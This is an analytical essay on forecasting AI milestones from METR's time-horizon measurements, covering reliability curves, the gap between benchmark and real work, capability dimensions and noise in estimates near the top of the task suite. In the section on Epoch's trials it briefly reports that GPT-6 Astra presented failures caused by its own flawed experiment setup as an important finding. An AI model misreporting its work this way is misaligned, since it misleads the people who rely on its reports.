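Some of the remaining work also consists of short tasks. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) used language models to estimate which of O*NET's 18,796 tasks a person could hand over completely and how many minutes each would take. Complete delegation was most likely for tasks of about 12 minutes. Longer tasks tended to combine several steps, and one step that required a person's judgment or approval was enough to prevent complete delegation. Many shorter tasks were part of physical or face-to-face work, and AI could not do them separately. The durations were model estimates rather than measurements, but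 the pattern suggests that F(h) would overstate automation in jobs with many brief personal exchanges.

The mix of work also changes as AI takes over short tasks. Employees of Anthropic reported that 27% of the work they did with Claude's help would not have happened otherwise, including exploratory analyses and nice-to-have tools. Suppose AI does 24 of every 100 hours of work in a job, and its low cost leads the company to give it another 100 hours of short tasks. AI then does 124 hours out of 200, or 62%, although its horizon has not changed and it has replaced no more of the original work. The engineers' own timesheets would shift the other way, toward long tasks, because the short ones would no longer appear in them. A forecaster can avoid both distortions by keeping the mix of work from before AI, but the threshold would then reflect little of any new work people have taken on, such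 as checking what AI produces.

### Whether AI can split long projects

If a few long tasks push the threshold up, AI systems might get around them by dividing projects into shorter parts, as managers do. But if this always worked, an AI that could do every one-second task could run the whole economy. Epoch AI calls that conclusion absurd, because dividing work creates new difficulties. Each part may need information from the others, and when the final result is wrong, someone has to work out which part caused it.

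Splitting a project does not by itself make success more likely. Tadepalli cites a model by Toby Ord in which an AI system has a constant chance of failing in each hour of human task time. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, such a system would complete a 200-hour project about 0.6% of the time. Dividing the project into twenty ten-hour parts leaves that figure unchanged, since the system has a 77% chance of completing each part and must complete all twenty. If a reliable test follows each part and the system gets up to three attempts at it, the chance of finishing the project rises to 79%. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which METR's data contradict, so the real improvement would be smaller.

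Splitting therefore works best when a planner can specify the parts in advance and test each one before the next depends on it, as in translating a large program into another language one well-tested module at a time. It is poorly suited to an investigation in which every result determines the next question, because nobody can list the parts at the start.

The Craft suite, a set of open-source programs that Malo and colleagues examined, shows that dividing up the writing of code can produce a lot of it quickly without yet producing dependable replacements for commercial software. Its developers set out to recreate 12 commercial products, including Photoshop and Excel, with the help of AI agents and many outside contributors. In 12 days the project grew to 2.6 million lines of code, and at least 61% of the recorded changes listed an AI co-author. But in their own plans, the developers rated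 the programs a median of 50% ready for real work.

A forecaster who lowers the threshold because AI can split projects into smaller tasks also risks counting that ability twice. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on AI agents, reports that the same model completes longer tasks when it runs in a better scaffold, or surrounding software. If a model in METR's scaffold can divide a 200-hour task and finish it, that success already lengthens the measured horizon. A lower threshold makes sense if a company's software divides work better than METR's. It also makes sense if people divide the work, but then their planning is a part of the job that AI has not automated.

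## Whether success on test tasks carries over to real work

An AI system could reach a forecaster's threshold on METR's tasks and still be unable to replace an engineer. It might fail too often for a company to rely on it, or the engineer's job might include work unlike anything in the suite. Forecasters have mostly allowed for both problems by raising the required horizon, as Lifland did when he turned six months of real work into ten years on METR's tasks. But the two problems require different evidence. How far to raise the horizon for reliability depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, which METR's data can partly show. Only trials on real work can show how far test results overstate performance on the job.

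### Converting a 50% horizon to higher reliability

The simplest model is Toby Ord's, in which a system has a constant chance of failing per unit of human working time. Ord proposed it in 2025 and found that it fitted METR's early data well. Success then decays like a radioactive sample, with the 50% horizon h as its half-life:

p = 2^(−t ÷ h)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so a system that completes half of its two-hour tasks completes a quarter of its four-hour ones. Solving for t gives the horizon at any level of reliability:

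horizon at p = h × log₂(1 ÷ p)

The 80% horizon is log₂(1.25), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, which is about a third. The 99% horizon is 0.0145 times the 50% horizon, or about one sixty-ninth.

METR's published horizons shrink faster than the formula predicts when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. For o3, the figures were 92 and 20 minutes, against a prediction of 30. The gap is larger for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but METR's figure was little more than one hour.

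A Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machine parts fail, can fit the steeper drop because it has one more parameter, κ:

p = e^(−(t ÷ s)^κ)

horizon at p = h × (log₂(1 ÷ p))^(1 ÷ κ)

The constant s only sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant when κ is 1, which reduces the formula to Ord's, and falls over time when κ is below 1. GPT-5's pair of horizons corresponds to a κ of 0.67 and o3's to 0.74. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Fergus Hamilton found a range of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading systems in January 2026, which includes both values. Ord then dropped the assumption of a constant rate and concluded that failure rates decline as a task goes on.

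The table applies these curves, and METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, to a system with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The last column shows how long its successors would take to reach 27 hours at 99% reliability, if horizons double every 3.6 months and the curve keeps its shape.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Wait for 27 hours at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 22 months |
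| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 7.7 hours | 15 minutes | 24 months |
| METR's logistic, slope 0.8 | 4.8 hours | 5 minutes | 30 months |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 37 months |

The curves' 80% horizons agree to within about a factor of two, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 17. Data could in principle show which curve fits better, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the horizon at high reliability to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed such similar trends.

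Even the 80% figures are less reliable than they look. METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off one fitted logistic curve, so checking the constant-rate formula against them is mostly a comparison of two curves. Zhao refitted the data from METR's original suite and got slopes of 1.07 for o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5. If GPT-5's 50% horizon stayed at 137 minutes, that slope would put its 80% horizon at 39 minutes, much closer to the constant-rate prediction. Opus 4.6's very low ratio may also be partly due to the fit, since its 80% horizon nearly doubled when Barry removed its failures on short tasks.

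### Whether the risk changes during a task

Ord's revised conclusion is that the longer a system has worked on a single task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour. That would make long projects more likely to succeed. Zhao shows that Ord's evidence cannot support this conclusion, because a curve drawn across many tasks mixes changes in the risk of failure within each task with differences between tasks.

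For example, suppose that half the tasks at every length are hard and half are easy, and that a system has a half-life of one hour on the hard tasks and 16 hours on the easy ones. It would succeed on 73% of one-hour tasks, 36% of eight-hour tasks and 25% of sixteen-hour tasks. Anyone who treated all the tasks as one kind would calculate that the risk of failure falls from 27% in the first hour to about 4% an hour between the eighth and the sixteenth. But the hourly risk is constant for each kind of task. The calculated risk falls because, by eight hours, nearly all the successes are on easy tasks.

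Zhao proves that constant failure rates that differ between tasks could produce any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less. Even failure rates that rise during every task could produce the same curve. METR could not rule out either possibility, however precisely it measured the curve.

Repeated runs of the same task contain more information. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the rate falls, the two-hour task is easier, since its second hour is safer than a fresh first hour. If it rises, the two-hour task is harder. In Zhao's model, where k is the Weibull parameter within a task, this becomes

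chance that two runs both succeed at length t = chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t

Zhao applied this to METR's public records, about 41,600 runs on the original suite and 24,000 on version 1.1. No system had a 95% interval entirely on the side of falling rates. For the five strongest systems on the original suite, comparisons between runs from different batches suggested rising rates. On version 1.1, nine of the ten strongest systems seemed to have rising rates when Zhao used all the tasks, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

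All of this assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task, only longer. If it isn't, the same results could mean that difficulty for an AI system grows faster than the time a human needs. Distinguishing the two explanations would require cutting the same task to several lengths and testing AI systems on each version repeatedly.

A forecaster converting a 50% horizon into an 80% one can ignore the dispute, because the conversion uses the curve across tasks. The dispute matters more for plans to make AI systems reliable over long projects, which depend on when errors enter a run and whether anything can catch them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original fault typically entered 18% of the way through. The sample contains no successful runs to compare with,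 so this does not show that early work is riskier. But in 72% of the failed runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the end, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A separate checker that read this evidence might therefore improve reliability even if the underlying model stayed the same, though Wang and colleagues did not build one.

### How clean the test tasks are

Higher reliability on METR's tasks would not help with work that the tasks leave out. Kwa and colleagues listed five ways their tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. No task requires the system to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require it to use a scarce resource sparingly, few penalise a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the system changes it.

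Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, takes this list as grounds for rejecting the whole measure. Kwa and colleagues had scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, and no system they tested passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the main result. The figure itself is now out of date, since the systems dated from early 2025 or before. Witkin also objects to the human completion times. METR paid people by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly, and only the fastest person on each task got the bonus for speed.

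Witkin also worries that systems may have memorised answers. Of 35 HCAST task families that Witkin could identify, 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks. Memorisation probably explains little of the overall trend, because Barry found that leaving out METR's public tasks changed most systems' horizons by only 5–10%.

METR agrees that its tasks are much "cleaner" than paid work, and reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. Kwa's January note for METR adds that benchmark developers mostly write tasks they expect AI to manage within a year or two, and so tend to pick work where progress comes soonest. Kwa also reports that AI success did not correlate with the price of a job on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark OpenAI built from freelance programming jobs, even though price should roughly track the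 hours a job takes. Kwa does not know why. If length predicts failure poorly on real jobs, a threshold in hours is hard to apply to them.

### Trials on judgment and on real work

In November 2026 METR tried to cover some of what its suite had left out. Newsroom America, summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Companies improve AI systems' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. This method is harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to confirm.

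METR's graded ratings showed progress that a count of useful designs would not have shown. On designing tests, newer systems such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", while systems a year earlier were rated "clearly below the bar". Two points on a verbal scale are not enough to fit a growth curve, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

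*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports how six AI systems performed on the work of Epoch AI's own employees. Mantell and Stewart describe the test as 11 realistic tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The systems had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

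Hong and colleagues would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision, so those scores did not mean that the systems could do 65% of the work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models under test too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. The systems did better on clearly defined coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgment.

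Newer systems have not changed this conclusion. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again tested six systems on real Epoch tasks, and none met the employee standard. The two in the title had the highest ECI scores of all. So even the highest-scoring systems are still below the level at which one small research organisation would hand over these jobs, though the result doesn't show how many more ECI points they would need.

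The shortfall could close quite suddenly. If a piece of work has ten requirements and a system has an independent 90% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only 35% of the time. At 99% for each, it meets all ten 90% of the time, so a fairly small gain on each requirement would turn a system that usually fails at the job into one that usually succeeds. Fable 5.1 has already reached the point of usually succeeding on one of Epoch's tasks, a basic charting task. It usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues removed the task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

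OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers much more work, because it draws on tasks that the company's researchers gave AI agents in their everyday work. In October the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing complex code for inference, the process of running a trained model.

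These percentages allow a rough comparison with METR's scale. If the typical task length is three hours, and success falls with length as it does on METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, a 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours. METR's highest November estimate for a public system was 27 hours, about eleven times as long. At the current pace, an elevenfold increase takes about a year.

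Part of that gap may come from measuring task length by different people's working times. METR's scale uses newcomers' times. If OpenAI's two to four hours are the working time of researchers who know the company's systems, the same tasks would count as longer on METR's scale, and the agents' real shortfall would be smaller than elevenfold.

### Whether the gap is constant

METR's defenders reply that a constant gap, like a uniform error in the human times, leaves the trend unchanged and only moves the date. The delay is

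delay = doubling time × log₂(gap)

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a tenfold overstatement delays every milestone by a year. Kwa and colleagues similarly argued that even with a tenfold error, AI agents would within a decade be doing many tasks that take people days or weeks.

Witkin answers that the errors are unlikely to be uniform. A specialist may be hardly faster than a generalist on a five-minute task but far faster on a long one. Correcting the human times would then reduce them most for long tasks and flatten the trend. Lifland instead expected the advantage of knowing the code to shrink on longer tasks. METR's comparison with its maintainers involved only a few small problems, so it cannot show whether Witkin or Lifland is right.

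The gap could also grow because companies train their systems on the kinds of work that benchmarks contain. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of its four measures, and those three concentrate on programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on the fourth, a set of machine-learning problems that systems attempt without outside tools, a setup that companies have not focused on in training. But Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for that measure, so it might have missed a change.

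Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is already growing. Naam compared horizons at 80% success inside OpenAI and Google with those implied by the same systems' ECI scores. The implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap would delay a milestone by about 18 months if it stayed constant, but Naam says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

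OpenAI's success rates can support a different reading. On the same assumptions as before, 23% success in March implies a 50% horizon of about 40 minutes. Reaching October's two and a half hours means growing by a factor of 3.7 in seven months, or doubling every 3.7 months, almost exactly METR's pace. But this agreement depends heavily on the assumed slope of 0.8. With a slope of 1.2, the doubling time would be 5.6 months, and with 0.5 it would be 2.3 months. Naam's comparison also uses 80% success and a shorter period. If agents improved mainly on tasks they already had some chance of completing, the 50% horizon could keep pace while the 80% horizon fell behind.

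Another weakness of company records as evidence of a trend is that people choose which tasks to give agents. As agents improve, researchers give them harder work, which holds the success rate down. Researchers also learn which jobs suit an agent, which pushes the rate up. Epoch removes tasks that AI can do, which is sensible for a test of what AI still can't do, but average scores from successive versions would understate progress.

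A better test would keep one set of real assignments fixed and secret, and give it to each new system and several old ones. People who know the work would need to do the same assignments under timed conditions, and reviewers would need to judge all the results by one standard without knowing who had produced them. Forecasters could then fit a doubling time to the real work and compare it with METR's for the same systems. If the two doubling times matched, the gap between real work and test tasks would be a constant factor. Doing this at both 50% and 80% success would help, since a gap that widened only at 80% would point to poor reliability rather than missing skills.

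Such a test would have to run for some time. If the gap doubled every year, real-work horizons would double every 5.1 months instead of every 3.6. After seven months they would be only a third shorter than a constant gap implies, which is easy to miss because a few tasks can move a horizon by more than that. After two years they would be a quarter as long as a constant gap implies, which is much harder to dismiss. The difference also matters for dates, because going from two and a half hours of real work to a working month of 167 hours takes about six doublings. That is 22 months if the gap is constant and 31 if it doubles every year.

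Forecasters could learn something in less than two years by using existing systems to estimate how benchmark scores translate into success on a company's tasks, publishing a prediction for the next system, and checking whether it does as well as predicted. If the predictions were repeatedly too high, the gap between benchmark scores and success on real work would be growing. That gap may not be one fixed number, since in METR's original data AI systems' lag on messier tasks was about twice as long for tasks under an hour as for longer ones.

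## Whether coding and general milestones fit on one scale

Forecasters often place AGI on the same scale as automated coding, but further along. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, while Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) covers virtually all cognitive work. Forecasters can therefore use scores on software tasks to predict when a milestone like TED-AI will be reached only if AI systems' other abilities rise predictably with their coding ability.

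### The one-dimension assumption

Put more exactly, a single score S has to fix what a system can do in every domain:

ability in domain i = fᵢ(S)

Each fᵢ rises with S, but the curves can differ. If AI systems were always as good with spreadsheets as they had been with code two years earlier, one score would still determine both abilities. The assumption fails if two systems have the same score but one is clearly better at coding and the other at mathematics.

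If a milestone requires a certain level in each of several domains, its threshold is the score at which AI reaches the required level in the last of them. Suppose AI reaches that level in legal research at a score of 165, in coding at 170 and in managing people at 200. Coding is then automated at 170, but a milestone that requires all three is reached only at 200. A forecaster can't estimate that 200 from coding data, however much there is. They need to know how performance in the slowest domain changes with the score, and that domain is usually the one with the least data.

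### How many dimensions benchmark scores have

Researchers can test the assumption by checking whether systems that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. Epoch AI calculated correlations between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall together perfectly. The median was roughly 0.7 to 0.8, both for pairs from the same category and for pairs from different ones. The median correlation between a benchmark and the ECI was higher, at 0.90, though the lowest was 0.46. The ECI is calculated from these same benchmarks, so some correlation is expected.

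Part of this agreement comes from comparing old systems with new ones. As Epoch AI points out, systems released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose two unrelated skills each improve by one unit a year because companies work on both, and individual systems stray from each trend independently, with a standard deviation of half a unit. For systems released evenly over T years,

correlation = (T² ÷ 12) ÷ (T² ÷ 12 + 0.25)

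Over three years the correlation is 0.75, close to what Epoch AI found, but among systems from a single year it is only 0.25. Two skills can therefore look closely related even when neither helps with the other.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for separate dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between systems. The first sum accounted for about half of the variance and gave similar, positive weights to the main benchmarks, so it works as a measure of general ability. The second was of borderline statistical significance. Systems that ranked high on it were better at tasks that involve acting over many steps, and worse at vision and very hard mathematics, than their general ability would suggest. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the bottom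 five were all OpenAI systems. The remaining components looked like noise. However, the analysis filled in missing scores from the most similar systems, which may have made systems look more alike than they are.

A single dimension is harder to defend when the scale also includes people. The four-axis version of the ECI puts the best AI systems above every human group on scientific knowledge but below domain experts on abstract puzzles. Because TED-AI is defined by comparison with human experts, this is a more serious problem for it than Claude's unusual profile is.

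Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for a dominant first component, "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs tasks that look unrelated, so a company that improves it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate, and companies pay to improve each one because customers want them all. AlphaGo fits the contingent explanation, since it beat the best human Go players but could do nothing else. Early language models fit the deep explanation, because training them to predict ordinary web text made them better than specialised systems at many language tasks. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation. Epoch AI counts Claude's profile as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its systems were not exceptional at advanced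 mathematics at the time. The large sums companies spend on specialised training data are stronger evidence for it.

The difference matters most near the coding milestones, because a company close to automating its own research might put most of its effort into that. If the contingent explanation is right, its systems could then improve quickly at coding but slowly at law or medicine. The relation between the score and those other abilities would no longer hold at the point where the forecast depends on it.

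### Time horizons in other domains

A forecaster can also measure time horizons separately for each kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) does this with existing benchmarks that had public scores and some indication of how long the tasks take people. Where METR had results for tasks of different difficulty, it fitted its usual logistic curve. Where it had only an overall percentage score, it assumed the curve had the average slope from its own task suite and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave results within a factor of two of the full method's.

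| Kind of task | 50% horizon, mid-2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, contest mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer by sight | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | measured differently | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | not meaningful | not meaningful |

Computer use fits a single scale fairly well. With a doubling every four months, a fiftyfold gap equals a lag of about two years, and a constant lag is compatible with a single scale. But the lag may not be constant. On OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, the developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. If one weak skill causes most of the failures, a company could close much of the gap by fixing that skill, without making its systems more capable in general.

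Self-driving is a worse fit. At these rates, coding horizons would double five times for every doubling in self-driving. TED-AI does not require driving, but if a cognitive skill it does require improved that slowly, TED-AI would be far beyond the coding milestones.

Time horizons don't work as a measure of how well models answer questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating this slow decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR thinks length matters little here because questions about longer videos don't necessarily take more steps to answer. A scale in hours therefore can't include such tasks, but an index like the ECI can because it uses only scores.

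METR's comparison also provides little evidence about the domains where AI is weakest. Computer use was the only domain with short horizons, so the data cannot show whether weak domains tend to catch up or stagnate. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mainly on skills that these benchmarks hardly cover. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Crossing a thousandfold range would take ten doublings, or three years at the pace METR reported in November 2026, if the weakest domains improve as fast as software.

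### Easily checked software tasks

Horizons differ widely even within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is about software engineering tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. Greenblatt estimated that 50% horizons on these tasks were about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, up from the ratio of about four he had previously expected, and thought a ratio of well over 100 was plausible. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons seemed to be a half to a third as long as on METR's suite.

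METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out shortly before Greenblatt made these estimates. The ratios would put its horizon at 4 to 6 hours on company tasks and 240 hours on easily checked ones. That gap is between five and six doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the November pace. The 240-hour figure is close to the 250 hours Jurkovic proposed for a superhuman coder, but Jurkovic meant an 80% horizon, and Greenblatt thinks horizons at high reliability are much shorter.

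Greenblatt attributes the long horizons to feedback. An AI system can write a set of tests and then keep improving its program against them, so a bad decision rarely ruins the result. Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years of work. The AI agents appeared to complete 3 to 12 months' worth, though the code was low quality. On an AI research task with few easy gains left, they made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress, mostly because they were poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue.

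Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, gives similar evidence on easily checked work. AI systems have to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code and match its output exactly. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and the best versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The systems had probably seen the original programs in training, but memory does not seem to explain most of the results, because they rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they apparently had.

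Some of these projects may be shorter than they look. A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that a large team could finish them even if each member worked for only a few days, by fixing one failing test at a time. On that view, the horizon might be closer to a week than a year, and Greenblatt agreed that this was reasonably likely. METR's rule that separable work does not count as one long task supports the commenter. Measuring length this way would narrow the gap between rebuilding software and doing research, but AI would still be much better at rebuilding software.

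A single scale could accommodate a fixed gap, because each kind of task could have its own curve. But in Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt gives a reason to expect the gap to change. He thinks AI systems' judgment is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out long tasks. Outside the fields in which companies train AI intensively, judgment seems to depend mostly on pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of data), where progress may be two to three times slower than AI progress overall. Two companies could then reach the same score, one through more pretraining and the other through more practice on checkable tasks, and the first company's system would have better judgment.

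### Research taste as a second quantity

The AI Futures Project allows for this difference by tracking research taste separately from coding. In its model, better coding lets a company run experiments faster, and better taste lets it learn more from each one. After finding the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder (AC), the model calculates how good the AI's taste is at that point and how quickly that taste improves to the level of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The project estimated the speed of improvement from how fast AI systems had moved through the human range on various other measures.

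The distance between the two milestones depends on how quickly research taste improves with effective compute. Suppose the AC has the taste of a median researcher and the best researcher is three standard deviations better. If taste improves by one standard deviation for each tenfold increase in effective compute, a SAR needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as an AC. If taste improves by two standard deviations, a SAR needs only about 32 times as much. The coding trend alone is not enough to determine which rate is right.

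In any single run of the model, one number, effective compute, determines both coding skill and taste. The relation between the two skills varies across runs because the project assumes that their rates of improvement are correlated but lets each vary. It therefore keeps a single scale but treats the distance between the AC and the SAR as unknown. Kokotajlo was uncomfortable with how the December 2025 model tied taste to time horizons. He thought it was a better guess that taste would be improving significantly by the time AI agents were speeding up coding tenfold or a hundredfold.

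Estimates of current taste are also indirect. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In the typical remaining run, AI had reached the taste of a median researcher by September. Their simpler extrapolation started from a lower level. However, Newsroom America reported that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests in their November trial useful. The trial covered only public systems and one kind of research design, so it does not refute the estimate, but it is a reason to doubt that an AI's taste can be inferred from how much it speeds up research.

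The step from a SAR to TED-AI has even less support. The model tracks only two skills, coding and research taste, and the project calls its translation from them to general ability very rough. The best reason to expect TED-AI soon after a SAR is that a company could use the SAR to develop training methods for law, engineering or any other field. The project's thought experiment for TED-AI also gives the system three months to prepare, so it need not know every job at the start if it can learn quickly. But fields differ in how fast they provide feedback, and better AI research cannot make a year-long medical trial finish in a week. How well AI codes or chooses experiments therefore does not by itself determine how long other fields will take to follow.

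Forecasters' median dates can exaggerate this delay. Greenblatt defines AI R&D parity as the point at which the leading AI company would do better to fire everyone working on AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020. If parity arrives before 2035, Greenblatt's median wait from parity to TED-AI is about 1.75 years, but the median dates for the two milestones are about 3.5 years apart. The gap between the dates is larger because both milestones have some chance of coming very late, and these long delays add up, pushing the later median further out.

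### Ability, adoption and output

Some milestones describe what happens in the world rather than what an AI system can do. Transformative AI, the subject of Cotra's forecast, has to match the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters can also extrapolate AI companies' revenue until it makes up most of the world economy. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that the leading companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The project gives this calculation some weight, but says it is unclear what level of revenue would count as AGI.

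A capability score can't determine when AI will reach milestones defined by revenue or economic output. The same AI system earns less if competitors offer something equally good, and its effect on output depends on regulation, chip supply and how fast employers reorganise their work. Revenue can still help indicate ability, and the AI Futures Project uses it as one way to locate the automated coder (AC) milestone, but this assumes that the relation between revenue and ability holds steady.

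Greenblatt's "AI stack + conflict parity" depends on physical resources as well as AI ability. It requires AI to be worth more than all the people who maintain and improve the AI supply chain or help to win wars, including those in mining, construction and manufacturing. A country could therefore reach this milestone before or after TED-AI, depending on its industrial capacity, such as how many robots it has.

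Even automated coding depends partly on resources, because a company with more chips can run more copies of an AI system. The AI Futures Project therefore includes a computing budget in its definition of an automated coder.

| Milestone | What it depends on | Place on a scale built on coding |
|---|---|---|
| AC | Coding ability | A threshold, if the tasks resemble a company's own |
| SAR | Coding and research taste | A threshold only with a separate estimate of taste |
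| TED-AI | The cognitive skill that AI masters last | A lower limit |
| AI stack + conflict parity | Ability, robots and industrial capacity | None |
| Transformative AI, or most of world revenue | Ability, adoption and investment | None |

By definition, TED-AI matches the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including coding and AI research, so the coding score an AC needs is a lower limit for TED-AI. A low coding score can therefore rule out TED-AI, but even a very high one is not enough to confirm that it has arrived.

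## Extending the trend past the longest measured tasks

Every central estimate of the time horizon required for automated coding is longer than the tasks that produced METR's trend. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, and the hardest tasks in version 1.1 take about 30 hours. The table shows how far four of the estimates exceed 30 hours, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

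| Estimate | Hours | Multiple of 30 hours | Doublings beyond 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, superhuman coder | 250 | 8 | 3 |
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder (April 2026) | 2,000 | 67 | 6 |
| Lifland, superhuman coder | 20,000 | 670 | 9 |
| Lifland, Automated Coder | 250,000 | 8,300 | 13 |

METR added longer tasks in November 2026, but the highest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported was still only 27 hours. That is a 50% horizon, while the thresholds in the table are 80% horizons. On METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about five hours, so the thresholds are between two and three doublings further away than they appear in the table.

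### Why estimates become noisy near the top

On an ordinary benchmark, scores bunch together as systems approach the maximum. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which leading systems have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a system that answers correctly can hardly score higher. Time horizons instead spread out, because METR places a horizon between the tasks a system usually completes and those it usually fails. Once a system completes most of the longest tasks, few failures remain to limit the estimate from above.

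Suppose a suite has 20 tasks of 16 hours each, and the slope of the curve is 0.8. A system that completes 10 of them has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and one that completes 11 has a horizon of 21 hours. With 18 successes the horizon is about 250 hours, and with 19 it is about 635. One more success multiplies the estimate by 1.3 in the middle of the range and by 2.5 near the top. A system that completes all 20 has no finite estimate.

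Claude Opus 4.6 was getting close to that point. Cotra counted 19 software tasks of more than eight hours in METR's suite, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the pace METR reported in November, the two ends of that interval are 13 months of progress apart. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. (Becker was starting from an earlier figure of about 14.5 hours. METR corrected a mistake in its fitting in March.)

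Adding tasks to the suite reduces the uncertainty in time-horizon estimates, but not for long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported at the end of January that the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate on the original suite and 2.3 times on version 1.1. Three weeks later, METR published a result for Opus 4.6 with an upper end more than five times the estimate.

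The 80% horizon reaches the 16-hour ceiling later than the 50% horizon does. With a slope of 0.8, it gets there only when the 50% horizon is about 90 hours, two and a half doublings past 16 hours. METR could in principle follow the 80% trend on the same tasks for about nine months after the 50% horizon had passed the ceiling. This would be useful to forecasters, since most thresholds for automated coding are 80% horizons. But the 80% figure depends more on the shape of the fitted curve, as Barry's alternative fits showed.

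### What longer tasks cost

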